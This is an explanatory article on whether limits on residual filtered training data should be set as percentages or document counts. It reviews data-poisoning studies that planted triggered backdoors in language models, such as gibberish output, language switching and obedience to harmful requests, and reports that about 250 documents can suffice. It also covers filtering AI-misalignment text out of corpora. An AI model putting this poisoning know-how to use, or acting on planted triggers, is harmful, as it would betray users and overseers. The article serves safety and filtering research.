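# Why percentage limits on filtered training data fail when a fixed number of documents is enough

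## What a percentage limit on training data promises

Developers filter training data by removing text on chosen subjects, so that the finished language model knows little about those subjects or picks up fewer habits from them. No filter catches everything, and what gets through is usually described as a percentage of the training data, such as 0.1% or 0.01%. A fixed percentage allows more documents through as training sets grow. Whether the risk grows too depends on how models learn from rare text, and some experiments suggest that the share of documents hardly matters for certain behaviours compared with their number.

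### From corpus to model

A large language model begins as a huge set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. A training program changes them a little at a time so that the model gets better at predicting the next token in a text. A token is a short word, a piece of a longer word or a punctuation mark. The text used for training is called the training corpus, and it is made up of documents, such as web pages, articles and transcripts. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models on about 500 billion tokens of English web text, made up of 409,935,485 documents averaging about 1,220 tokens each.

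Training happens in stages. Pretraining uses by far the most text, nearly all of it general. Midtraining, which O'Brien and colleagues call annealing, follows on a smaller, higher-quality mix. Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant, using example conversations and pairs of answers in which one is better than the other. For example, *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) used 500 billion tokens for pretraining and 50 billion for midtraining. Its post-training used 2.15 million conversations, then roughly 270,000 pairs of answers.

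A restricted corpus is one from which developers have deliberately removed text on chosen subjects. Tice and colleagues restricted the data in the first two stages of training and gave all their models the same post-training. The restriction applies only to the corpus, so a model can still encounter the removed subjects later. O'Brien and colleagues removed text related to biological weapons and found that their filtered models could still use such knowledge when the prompt supplied it.

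The crudest filter is a blocklist, a list of terms that mark a document for removal. O'Brien and colleagues used a blocklist of 6,178 terms, which a language model had extracted from scientific papers. They flagged every document that contained two or more of the terms, which was 8.42% of the pretraining documents. A classifier is more discriminating. It is a smaller model trained on labelled examples to score each document, and developers remove the documents that score above a chosen threshold. The two work well in sequence, because looking up words takes little compute and the classifier then has to score only the documents that the blocklist has flagged. On the midtraining data, adding the classifier reduced the share of documents removed from 9.36% to 4.96%.

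A filter's recall is the share of target documents that it removes, and its precision is the share of removed documents that were targets. The biology blocklist had a recall of about 98% on two labelled test sets. Its precision was 58% on one and 44% on the other, so about half of the documents it removed were harmless.

Tice and colleagues made the same trade when they filtered out documents about AI. Some terms in their blocklist, such as "OpenAI" and "HAL 9000", were enough to flag a document by themselves. Others, such as "robot", counted only if the document also contained a word like "kills" or "dangerous". The list flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data. One of the flagged midtraining documents is a podcast transcript in which the host promotes a free networking course at length before his guest remarks that humans would be at war with any other equally intelligent species. Tice and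 colleagues accepted such losses because they wanted to catch all 230 of their labelled examples of AI misalignment and similar conflicts while removing less than 10% of the training data.

That 10% limits how much of the corpus the filter can remove. It doesn't limit how much of the targeted text the filter can miss. The 8.42% and 9.30% are also shares of text removed, so they don't limit it either. A filter can remove a tenth of a corpus and leave behind almost none of the text it targets, or quite a lot of it.

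### Why take AI out of the corpus

The reason with the most research behind it is called self-fulfilling misalignment. The web is full of stories, articles and technical papers about AI systems that deceive people or resist shutdown. A model trained to predict this text and then told to act as an AI assistant may draw on it for its idea of how AI assistants act. Tice and colleagues tested this with multiple-choice scenarios. On one set of questions, the model trained on the unfiltered corpus picked the misaligned action 45% of the time, and the model trained on the filtered corpus picked it 31% of the time. They tested only one family of fairly small models, without repeat runs to show how much the result varies by chance. Alexander Turner, a DeepMind researcher who works on the problem, called the idea still "pretty hypothetical" in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be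 a problem*.

Another worry is what a model could learn about its own situation. To mislead its overseers reliably, it would need to know that it is in training and something about the tests it will face, and much of that information is on the web. Tice and colleagues generally got better results from adding text about well-behaved AI systems than from filtering, but they still see a use for filters here. For example, filters could remove detailed discussion of how overseers monitor a model's written-out reasoning, because that discussion could help a model infer when someone is watching.

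Restricted corpora also help researchers test whether a behaviour comes from web text about AI, because the test needs a comparison model that never trained on such text. Tice and colleagues built the filter in *Alignment Pretraining* mainly for this purpose, and they say that such a blunt blocklist is probably unsuitable for production models.

The drawback of filtering is that it removes useful technical text about machine learning, which a model meant to help with AI research could hardly do without. In the one case at hand, the loss in general ability was small. After post-training, the filtered model of Tice and colleagues averaged 0.48 across seven benchmarks, compared with 0.49 for the unfiltered one.

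How much a developer has to remove depends on which of these reasons applies. *AI discourse* is any text about AI systems, including news, fiction and research. *Self-description* is the narrower category of text that a model could take as a statement of what it is or how it behaves, such as "as an AI language model, I...". The blocklist of Tice and colleagues flagged a local news story about a public meeting on military AI. That story is AI discourse, but a model probably would not take it as a description of itself.

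Text by AI systems is different from text about them. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 24% of crawlable web pages in August 2026 contained text that a language model had written or edited. Most of that text need not be about AI. A page of machine-written gardening tips belongs to neither class, unless the publisher also pasted in the chatbot's opening disclaimer, in which case the page contains self-description.

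### The share and the number

Let *N* be the number of documents in the corpus after filtering. The residual documents are those on the removed subject that are still there; their number is the residual count, *K*, and their share of the corpus is the residual fraction, *f*. The three hang together in the simplest possible way:

*K* = *f* × *N*

Suppose a corpus has one billion documents, of which 1%, or ten million, are about AI systems. The corpus size is realistic, at a bit more than twice that of O'Brien and colleagues' pretraining corpus, while the 1% is an assumption that keeps the arithmetic easy. (The 9.30% that Tice and colleagues flagged is not a reliable estimate of the true figure, since their blocklist was deliberately overinclusive.) The developer filters the corpus and replaces the removed documents with others, so that *N* remains one billion. If a rule says that at most 0.01%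 of the result may be about AI systems, it allows 0.0001 × 1,000,000,000 = 100,000 residual documents.

For the next model, the developer collects ten billion documents and keeps the 0.01% limit, which now allows one million. The reported percentage is the same for both models. To hold the count at 100,000, the developer would have had to tighten the limit to 0.001%.

Whether the second model is worse off depends on which of two rules holds. Under the *fraction rule*, the effect of the residual documents depends on *f*, so both corpora are equally safe, and reducing the larger one to 100,000 residual documents would make it safer than the smaller one. Under the *count rule*, the effect depends on *K*, which equals *f* × *N*, so the same percentage becomes less safe as *N* grows.

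O'Brien and colleagues updated their models' parameters after every batch of 4,194,304 tokens, or about 3,400 documents of average length. If 0.01% of documents are residual, one turns up in roughly every third batch, whether the corpus has one billion documents or ten billion. But a single pass takes some 290,000 batches for the smaller corpus and 2.9 million for the larger, so a model trained on the larger one trains on ten times as many residual documents. The fraction determines how often the model trains on a residual document, and the count is how many it has trained on by the end. The fraction should matter most if training on other text erases what the model learned from a rare document, whereas the count should matter most if each residual document has a lasting effect.

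The difference is greatest when an effect has a threshold. Suppose some unwanted behaviour appears once a model has trained on 300,000 documents of the right kind, a number invented for this example. Under the count rule, the developer's second model would show the behaviour and the first would not, though both met the same percentage limit. If the threshold were much lower, both models would show it. The AI company Anthropic reports from a joint study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute that 250 documents were enough to plant a simple hidden behaviour in models of very different sizes. In a corpus of one billion documents, 250 is 0.000025%, and a limit of 0.01% would allow 400 times as many.

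Those 250 documents were a deliberate data poisoning attack, and they all taught the model the same thing. The text a filter misses will be far more mixed. Still, the study bears directly on whether to set a limit as a percentage or a number of documents. According to Anthropic, earlier work on poisoning in pretraining typically assumed that an attacker controls some percentage of the data. Since larger models train on more data, the attacker would have to produce ever more text under that assumption, up to volumes that would probably never exist. A percentage limit on the text a filter misses likewise allows more of that text as the training data grows.

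### Why the percentage survives

Percentages have real advantages. They make corpora of different sizes comparable. Visokay and colleagues follow AI-generated text through 71 snapshots of the web between January 2019 and August 2026, and a raw count would have changed with the size of each snapshot as well as with how common AI-generated text was. Percentages can also be estimated from a sample. The whole series uses 5.1 million pages, and its 95% interval for the crawlable web in August 2026 is fairly narrow, at 22.9% to 24.4%. Finally, a percentage is the right unit for deciding whether a blocklist is too broad, because the developer wants to know what share of the training data it removes.

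None of this has much to do with how the remaining documents affect a model. An estimate can also be precise enough to describe the web but too imprecise for a strict limit. An error of a tenth of a percentage point hardly matters in an estimate of 24%, but in a corpus of one billion documents it amounts to a million documents, ten times what the 0.01% rule allows.

A percentage limit is ambiguous because it can refer to documents or to tokens. In O'Brien and colleagues' midtraining mix, web pages made up half the tokens but only 23% of the documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filter out single tokens and leave the rest of the document in place. With medical knowledge as their test case, they found that this suppressed the unwanted ability as effectively as removing whole documents, with less harm to other abilities. After token-level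 filtering, it is unclear what should count as a residual document. When filters remove whole documents, the count is well defined, and the poisoning experiments also count documents.

It is not yet known which of the two rules holds for text about AI systems, the case that matters here. Tice and colleagues list as an unanswered question whether a fixed quantity of data is enough to shape how a model behaves as an AI, or whether the quantity has to grow with the model and its corpus. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern in its study extends to larger models or more complex behaviours. One rule may well hold for some effects and the other for the rest. An auditor approving a corpus still has to set a limit, even if nobody knows which rule holds for which effects.

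## Evidence that a fixed number of documents can be enough

An experiment can distinguish the count rule from the fraction rule only if it varies the corpus size, *N*. Since *K* = *f* × *N*, planting ten times as many documents in a corpus of fixed size also makes their share ten times as large, and a stronger effect could come from either change. The largest pretraining experiment to vary *N* appeared in October 2025, and its results support the count rule for the behaviours it covered.

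### What a corpus of fixed size can show

*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) assumes an attacker who controls 0.1% of the training tokens. The paper argues that this is realistic because, by an earlier estimate, a well-timed attacker could alter 6.5% of Wikipedia. Wikipedia made up 4.3% of the dataset the paper drew on, so such an attacker could alter about 0.27% of that dataset.

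Zhang and colleagues trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, and tried to plant four behaviours. Three depended on a trigger, a rare feature of the input that a model has learned to respond to in a particular way. After the trigger, the model was supposed to produce gibberish, repeat its prompt or obey a harmful request. The fourth behaviour, a preference for certain products or false facts, needed no trigger. All except obedience to harmful requests were still measurable after post-training. For the gibberish, they also lowered the poisoning rate in tenfold steps to 0.0001%, and the behaviour clearly survived at 0.001%.

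All of these models trained on 100 billion tokens, so a rate of 0.001% always meant one million planted tokens, and the experiment can't show whether the rate or the amount mattered. In a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, the same attack would take 100 million planted tokens if the rate is what matters, but still only one million if the amount is. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged that their runs were short, at about 5% of the full dataset, and asked for research on how the length of training changes the outcome.

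### Seventy-two models

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), the joint study that Anthropic reported, kept the gibberish behaviour but changed the design. The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio known as Chinchilla-optimal. The smallest model trained on 12 billion tokens and the largest on 260 billion.

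The researchers put 100, 250 or 500 planted documents at random positions in each corpus. Each document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. They chose gibberish partly because they could test for it in a model right after pretraining, whereas they could measure obedience to harmful requests only after post-training.

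To test each model, the researchers had it continue 300 ordinary text excerpts, with and without the trigger at the end, and computed the perplexity of its continuations. Perplexity measures how improbable a text's tokens are, so it is high for random text. The researchers considered the backdoor successfully planted if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

The attack failed at every model size with 100 planted documents but worked at every size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200. At an average of 1,680 tokens each, 250 documents come to 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The last column of the table below shows how many documents, calculated at the same average length, would fit under a limit of 0.001% of tokens.

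| Model size (parameters) | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents within a 0.001% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 71 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 238 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 833 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 1,548 |

This limit would have protected the smallest model, because it would have admitted only 71 documents, fewer than the 100 that failed. For the largest model, it would have admitted six times the number that worked.

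The smallest number tested that succeeded was 250. The minimum effective count, the smallest number of documents that produces a measurable effect in a given training setup, must therefore lie between 100 and 250 here. Anthropic's published graphs narrow the range a little. The 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter models began producing gibberish after training on roughly 100 to 125 planted documents, while the 600-million-parameter model needed about 150 to 250. If anything, the larger models needed slightly fewer planted documents, even though these made up a far smaller share of their data.

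The timing within each run fits this too. A model with 500 planted documents in its corpus reaches the 125th a quarter of the way through training, and a model with 250 reaches it halfway through. Perplexity began to climb after about 20 to 25% of training in the runs with 500, at all four model sizes, and between 45% and 75% in the runs with 250.

These results also roughly agree with the older ones when measured in tokens. The minimum number of planted tokens was between 168,000 and 420,000 for Souly and colleagues, and probably between 100,000 and one million for Zhang and colleagues. The comparison is loose because the two teams wrote their planted documents differently and Zhang and colleagues tested after post-training.

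### Half the data and double the data

The comparison across model sizes can't separate the effect of a larger model from the effect of a larger corpus, because the two grow together. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models can learn from fewer examples. Perhaps the additional clean text weakens the planted documents, and the larger model happens to learn just fast enough to make up for it. A percentage limit would still be no safer, since developers usually give larger models more data. But the rule that a fixed number of documents is enough would be false, and a developer who trained a small model on a very large corpus would face less risk than the rule predicts.

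To check, Souly and colleagues also trained the 600-million- and 2-billion-parameter models on half and on double the usual amount of data, which changes *N* fourfold while the model size stays the same. This gave eight combinations of model and corpus size. They tested each combination with three numbers of planted documents and ran each configuration three times, for a total of 72 models.

The gibberish began after roughly the same number of planted documents in all three corpora. For the 600-million-parameter model, 100 planted documents did not produce gibberish in the half-size corpus, where they made up 0.0028% of the tokens, but 250 did in the double-size corpus, where they made up 0.0018%. If only the share mattered, the half-size run should have shown the behaviour at least as strongly as the double-size run. The 2-billion-parameter model shows the same pattern, with a failure at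 0.00084% and a success at 0.00053%.

These runs can't rule out a weaker effect of corpus size. If the minimum number of documents grew by 20% each time the corpus doubled, it would grow by 44% over a fourfold range. That increase could easily be hidden by the spread between 150 and 250 documents at which the 600-million model began to respond. Fine-tuning experiments cover a much wider range, but they involve a different kind of training.

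### A second behaviour, and the role of batches

Producing gibberish is easy to learn because the model only has to stop making sense. Souly and colleagues therefore tested a second behaviour, switching from English to German after a trigger, which requires the model to keep writing sensibly in another language. They used Pythia, a family of open models whose developers published intermediate checkpoints so that other researchers can resume training partway through. They took the 6.9-billion-parameter model from the midpoint of its training and continued training it with text that switched languages after the trigger.

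The planted share ranged from 0.1% to 5%, and Souly and colleagues tested the model repeatedly during training. When two runs had trained on the same number of planted texts, their success rates, meaning the proportion of triggered prompts that the model continued in German, were about the same. The run with the lower planted share had trained on more clean text by that point, so the extra clean text did not noticeably weaken the effect of the planted texts.

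They also started from three points in Pythia's training, after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches, with the same learning rate (which sets the size of each update to the parameters). In all three cases the model had learned the behaviour after four batches of only planted text, even though the latest version had already trained on four times as much clean text as the earliest.

Besides the number of documents, the density of planted text within a batch mattered. In a further set of runs, planted text filled 10%, 25% or 50% of a batch, and these batches came at every step, every second step or every fifth. The model needed more planted texts when the batches were denser, but for a given density, it hardly mattered how often they came.

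Souly and colleagues hypothesize that a model needs a certain number of sequential gradient steps on planted text, and they leave the idea for others to investigate. A gradient step is one update of the parameters, computed from one batch. Fifty planted documents contribute to fifty steps if each is in a different batch, but to only one step if they are all in the same batch. Crowding them together therefore wastes some of them, although denser batches did need slightly fewer steps. In the extreme case above, four steps were enough, but at 1,024 texts per batch they used more than 4,000 planted texts.

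If they are right, that would explain why the count rule works so well for rare text. Rare documents mostly arrive one to a batch, so the number of documents is nearly the same as the number of training steps that include one. For the batches of about 3,400 documents that O'Brien and colleagues used, this holds as long as the residual fraction stays well below one in 3,400, or 0.03%. Above that level, residual documents begin to share batches, and each additional one should matter less. The count rule would then overstate the danger of a filter that misses many documents, but would hardly overstate the danger of a strict one.

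The fraction rule depends on how much a model forgets. To measure this, Souly and colleagues continued the training with clean text alone, for at least 1,700 more steps in most of these runs. The German switching weakened slowly. In a run that began near the end of Pythia's training, the decline was roughly logarithmic, so each doubling of the clean training removed about the same amount.

How fast the planted behaviour faded also depended on how the planted text had been distributed. The attack initially worked almost perfectly on three models, but its success rate fell at different speeds. In one model it fell faster than in another at first, yet was higher after 3,000 steps. Souly and colleagues don't draw a rule from three cases. They noticed that clean training quickly stopped the model from responding to phrases that merely resembled the trigger, so the behaviour became more precise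 as it faded and harder to discover by accident.

### Fine-tuning with a hundred times more data

Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a comparatively small set of examples. It costs little, so researchers can vary the amount of clean data much more than in pretraining. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to obey harmful requests when they contained a trigger and refuse them otherwise. The number of planted examples determined whether the attack succeeded, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect.

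The same pattern held for OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, both for harmful requests and for switching to German. In the German case, the success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 planted examples, whether the training set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total. Fifty examples are 5% of the smallest set, and 90 are 0.09% of the largest.

The title of their paper promises only a *near*-constant number, and a formula they fitted to these German runs shows what "near" amounts to. With *N* for the number of examples in the set and *K* for the planted ones among them, the success rate *s* is about

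*s* = (2 / *N*)^(0.9^*K*)

Solving for *K* gives the number of planted examples needed to reach a given success rate:

*K* = ln( ln(*N* / 2) / −ln *s* ) / −ln 0.9

The required number of poisoned examples depends on the size of the training set only through the logarithm of a logarithm, which grows extremely slowly. For a success rate of 80%, going from 1,000 to 100,000 training examples raises the required number by about 17%. The formula that Souly and colleagues fitted to the Pythia runs doesn't include dataset size at all. They caution that many other functions would fit their data about as well, so it would be rash to extend the curve to a corpus of a billion documents.

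Other settings matter far more than the amount of clean data. With 1,000 examples in total, lowering GPT-3.5-turbo's learning rate by a factor of 16 raised the number of planted examples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. In Llama, planted examples worked best when they were spread evenly through the set. When they all came first, a long stretch of clean fine-tuning afterwards reduced the success rate to almost zero, whereas clean training removed the effect much less thoroughly in Pythia. The number of planted documents is therefore a good guide to their effect when they are scattered throughout training, as documents missed by a filter usually would be, but not when they are clustered near the beginning.

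Other teams have since found similar patterns in fine-tuning. Tan, Huang and Li (2025), in *The 'Sure' Trap*, report a threshold near 50 planted examples that barely changed between training sets of 1,000 and 10,000 examples or between models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, varied the numbers of planted and clean examples separately in 161 runs. They also found that success depended on the number of planted examples, not their share of the data, but models did not learn the planted behavior from fewer than 750. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), the number of planted examples needed for reliable success fell from about 23 in a model with 1.5 billion parameters to 15 or fewer in one with 7 billion.

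The minimum effective count thus ranges from about 15 to at least 750, depending on the model, the behaviour and the training method. 250 is not a general constant, although other researchers have begun to use it as a benchmark. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), for example, uses it as the target when estimating how many web pages an attacker would have to reach.

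### How far the result reaches

Every behaviour that Souly and colleagues planted was narrow and depended on a trigger. The triggers were such odd phrases that the model could learn practically nothing about them from the clean text. Self-description that gets past a filter is not tied to a rare phrase like this, and the model may well learn something different from other documents in the same context.

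More complicated behaviours may also need more documents. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found that a harmful behaviour planted in pretraining can survive in a finished AI agent. Their main runs used 100 billion tokens at every model size, so they also can't show whether the number of poisoned documents or their fraction of the data matters. In a few single runs that scaled the corpus with the model, 250 documents had no effect at any size. Model size doesn't reliably predict whether an attack will work, either. In *ToxScreen* (2026), an attempt to steer the sentiment of a model's answers worked at 1, 4, 8 and 12 billion parameters but collapsed at 7 and 70 billion.

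In pretraining, the evidence of Souly and colleagues stops at 13 billion parameters and 260 billion tokens, while commercial developers train on trillions of tokens. The count rule would have to hold at roughly ten times that scale or more to apply to them. It may well, given how little a hundredfold increase in data mattered in fine-tuning, but nobody appears to have repeated the 72-model comparison or extended it to larger models.

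Souly and colleagues also did not put their pretrained models through realistic post-training. They tried a simple imitation of it, with German questions and English answers. About 100 such examples cut German switching in GPT-3.5-turbo to below 30%, and a similar treatment brought it almost to zero in Pythia. These results are somewhat encouraging for developers, but the examples targeted the planted behaviour, which a developer can't do without knowing what the model learned from the leftover documents. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, ordinary post-training removed the obedience to harmful requests but not the gibberish.

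No one seems to have directly rebutted the fixed-number finding by December 2026, though some newer work finds that the share of poisoned data or the clean data itself matters. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) relates the rate of bad text to the loss of a model's general quality, rather than to the success of a trigger. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports that diluting planted fine-tuning data with clean data can strengthen its effect, which neither a fixed-number rule nor a percentage rule predicts.

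## When the fraction still matters

Nothing in the clean text competed with the triggers that Souly and colleagues planted, and they pretrained no model on more than twice the usual amount of data for its size. Text about AI systems usually shares a corpus with many other documents about the same questions, and commercial developers often train for much longer. Under those conditions, a fixed number of documents can lose its effect or, more surprisingly, start to have an effect it didn't have before.

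### Damage to general quality

For *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, researchers planted much the same kind of text as Souly and colleagues, a trigger followed by random characters or by a passage in French. But they measured something else, namely how much worse the model became at predicting ordinary text. They trained models of 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters and compared each with a clean twin of the same architecture, token budget and training schedule. If ε is the planted share of the tokens and Δ is the relative increase in perplexity on clean text, their results roughly follow a power law:

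Δ ≈ *C* × ε^*a*

The exponent *a* determines how quickly the damage shrinks as the share of planted text does. With *a* = 1, a tenth of the planted text does a tenth of the damage, and with *a* = 2 it does a hundredth. Standard theory predicts 2, because a small share ε of bad text moves the parameters by an amount proportional to ε, and near an optimum the loss rises with the square of the distance from it. But the fitted exponents were not whole numbers, and they changed with model size and during training, so no single curve could serve as a general rule.

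This is weaker evidence for the fraction rule than it looks. At the same point in training, a larger share of planted text also means a larger amount, so comparing rates there can't separate the two effects. The planted shares were also larger than in studies of triggered behaviours, and the paper warns that the law may not extend to very small shares. A developer whose filter leaves residual text at 0.01% of the training data has little reason to worry about general quality. The same kind of planted text can have a threshold effect on triggered prompts and a gradual effect on everything else.

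### Longer training and forgetting

Research on benchmark contamination poses a more serious problem for the count rule. Contamination happens when test questions end up in the training data and inflate a model's score. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, inserted questions from seven benchmarks at random positions in the training data and repeated each one between 4 and 144 times. They compared the model's accuracy on these questions with that on questions they had held back.

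One experiment tested the count rule directly by adding clean data while keeping the model and the number of repetitions fixed. A model with 124 million parameters, trained on twice the Chinchilla-optimal amount of data, did 18 percentage points better on questions that appeared 12 times in its training data. With 15 times the Chinchilla-optimal amount, the advantage was within the margin of error.

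The cause was forgetting. In another run, Bordt and colleagues inserted all the questions early, between one and two times the Chinchilla-optimal amount of training data, and then continued with clean text. By seven times that amount, even the questions repeated 144 times gave no advantage. Forgetting was incomplete when they trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, so new text seems to be important for forgetting. OLMo-7B, a larger open model with 7 billion parameters, also forgot rapidly. Four repetitions raised its accuracy by 17 points on average, and 13% of its remaining training removed 87% of that gain.

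Part of the explanation is weight decay, a standard setting that shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step. If the learning rate is γ and the weight decay is λ, each step multiplies the contribution of all earlier updates by 1 − γλ. With γ = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, about 5% of an update's direct contribution is left after 100,000 steps. Bordt and colleagues found that models forgot faster than this calculation implies. They estimate that by the end of training, OLMo-7B had probably forgotten the first 40% of its training data and Llama 3 405B the first 10%, but they based these estimates on the decay calculation and did not test what either model remembered.

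Forgetting of this kind can make the fraction of residual documents matter instead of their total number. Suppose a model retains only what it learned from the last 300 million documents. At a residual fraction of 0.01%, those include 30,000 residual documents, whether the whole corpus has one billion documents or ten billion.

Adding clean data did not weaken the effect of repeated questions when the model grew along with its data. Bordt and colleagues also trained models of increasing size, each on its Chinchilla-optimal amount of data. Questions repeated four times gave an advantage of 6 points at 124 million parameters, 11 at 350 million and 16 at both 774 million and 1.6 billion, even though the clean data grew about thirteenfold over this range. Larger models also forget more slowly. OLMo-7B has 5.9 times as many parameters as OLMo-1B, and it needed about 5.9 times as many tokens to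 forget to the same degree.

Developers who scale up model and corpus together should therefore expect something like the count rule. Those who train a model of the same size for longer, as many now do, may get something closer to the fraction rule. OLMo-7B was trained on 17.5 times the Chinchilla-optimal amount of data, and Llama 3 70B reportedly on more than 10 times, both far beyond the range that Souly and colleagues covered.

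It is unclear whether their triggers would have survived that long. Bordt and colleagues caution that models may forget random strings and other unique information differently from benchmark questions, and the German-switching behavior that Souly and colleagues studied did fade slowly. Self-description is ordinary prose, which might make it more like a benchmark question, but neither team tested it. It would also tend to be scattered through the corpus, and in the contamination experiments, questions spread evenly over training had a stronger effect than questions concentrated near the end.

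### Facts that are too rare to learn

A large number of documents may also have no effect for reasons other than forgetting. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed short biographies of invented people into web text, then tested whether a model could complete facts such as a person's birthplace or employer.

A model with 70 million parameters learned almost none of 320,000 biographies when they made up 25% or less of the training tokens. Above 30%, accuracy began to climb. A model with 410 million parameters, given 1.28 million biographies, had near-zero accuracy at a share of 30% and 80% accuracy at 40%. These shares are very large by the standards of filtering, but each biography was still rare. At a total share of 20%, each of the 320,000 biographies made up about 0.00006% of the tokens.

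Gu and colleagues then trained the smaller model 16 times as long at a share of 20%. Each biography appeared about 3,000 times, but the model's accuracy remained near zero. At higher shares, models of the same size had started to learn after a few hundred repetitions. In these runs, learning depended on how frequent the biographies were in the training data, and the number of repetitions was a poor predictor of it.

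Their explanation is that a model has limited room and fills it with whatever improves its predictions most. A fact that almost never comes up is worth less than one more common pattern in web text, however long training lasts. Larger models have more room, so they can afford rarer facts. In a separate experiment, Gu and colleagues gave the biographies different frequencies and looked for the lowest frequency at which models of different sizes still learned them. This threshold fell roughly as

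threshold frequency ∝ 1 / *M*^1.15

where *M* is the number of parameters. They found a similar pattern for facts from Wikipedia in the Llama-2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2 model families, with page views standing in for frequency.

Because the exponent is close to 1, a frequency threshold would look much like a nearly constant count if the model and corpus grew by the same factor. By this formula, a model ten times as large can learn facts about 14 times as rare. If its corpus is also ten times as large, the number of occurrences it needs falls by only about 30%. But if the corpus grows tenfold and the model stays the same size, the required number grows tenfold too. The contamination results show the same difference between scaling both and scaling only the data.

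Souly and colleagues varied the amount of data for models of fixed size and saw no such growth, at least over a fourfold range. One likely reason is that a single habit takes up much less of a model's capacity than hundreds of thousands of separate facts. Competition for capacity should therefore matter less for a model's idea of what an AI assistant is than for its knowledge of details about particular AI systems.

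Repetition also matters. Gu and colleagues discarded three quarters of the biographies for the 410-million-parameter model without reducing the total share of biographies in the mix. Each remaining biography therefore appeared more often, and accuracy rose from near zero to 23.5%. By the same logic, a thousand documents left after filtering that all repeat one claim about AI assistants could have more effect than a thousand that each make a different claim, but a limit on the number of documents would count both sets the same.

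### Preferences without a trigger

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* tests a case closer to the problem of residual text, because the planted behaviour needs no trigger. The researchers wrote short questions and answers that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They planted 40 of these at a time, repeated until they made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the pretraining tokens. With 20 further pairs, they measured how often the model assigned a higher probability to the answer favouring the chosen company than to the same answer with the names swapped.

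Clean models preferred the favoured company 52% to 55% of the time. The next table shows how many percentage points the planted text added to this figure, averaged over three pairs of companies. The second group of results comes from the same models after fine-tuning on ordinary chat and safety data. The training token counts are approximate, calculated from the researchers' 40 tokens per parameter.

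| Model size (parameters) | Training tokens | Before fine-tuning: 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% | After fine-tuning: 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 2.6 billion | +3.0 | +9.5 | +18.6 | +1.8 | +5.5 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | 6 billion | +4.7 | +16.0 | +20.1 | +3.1 | +5.3 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | 10 billion | +6.5 | +15.1 | +19.6 | +4.2 | +2.9 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | 28 billion | +11.1 | +17.6 | +20.7 | +1.5 | +2.7 | +0.9 |
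| 1.3 billion | 52 billion | +11.2 | +18.7 | +19.0 | +2.3 | +3.3 | +2.6 |

Before fine-tuning, a higher rate produced a larger shift in nearly every case. This is only limited support for the fraction rule, because larger models were trained on more data, and the same rate meant 20 times as much planted text for the largest model as for the smallest. A limit of 0.001% would have permitted a shift of 3 points in the smallest model and 11 in the largest.

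The amount of planted text predicts the shift in a model's preferences better than the rate does. The smallest model at 0.01% and the 709-million-parameter model at 0.001% both trained on somewhat under 300,000 planted tokens, and their preferences shifted by 9.5 and 11.1 points. With between 2.6 and 2.9 million planted tokens, the same two models shifted by 18.6 and 17.6 points. The match is not always this close. The 150-million-parameter model shifted by 16.0 points with 600,000 planted tokens, while the largest model shifted by only 11.2 with 520,000. Model size also varies in these comparisons and may account for some of the pattern.

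After fine-tuning, neither predicts the result well. For the largest model, the result stayed between 2.3 and 3.3 points across a hundredfold increase in the rate, and differences that small could easily be noise with so few test questions. At the highest rate, the smallest model kept about 40% of its original shift and the largest about 14%, even though the fine-tuning data was not designed to counteract the planted texts. This decline is more encouraging than the persistence of gibberish in Zhang and colleagues' models. But the planted texts were about cars, aircraft and vaccines. Fine-tuning teaches a chatbot a good deal about how to present itself, so it could either overwrite or reinforce self-description from pretraining.

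### Clean text that strengthens an effect

In *Homeopathic Learning*, adding clean text brought out a planted behaviour that was otherwise absent. The main experiment relies on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another copy of the same model through data unrelated to the trait. The researchers told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on 5,000 of these lists, which contained no German words.

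The copy fine-tuned on the 5,000 planted number lists alone never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the model had written without the German instruction, mostly for users with other names or none. The copy fine-tuned on this larger set gave German answers to 72% of the prompts that mentioned Michael and still answered everyone else in English. Longer training doesn't explain the difference, because the 5,000 planted lists alone had no effect even after the same number of training steps.

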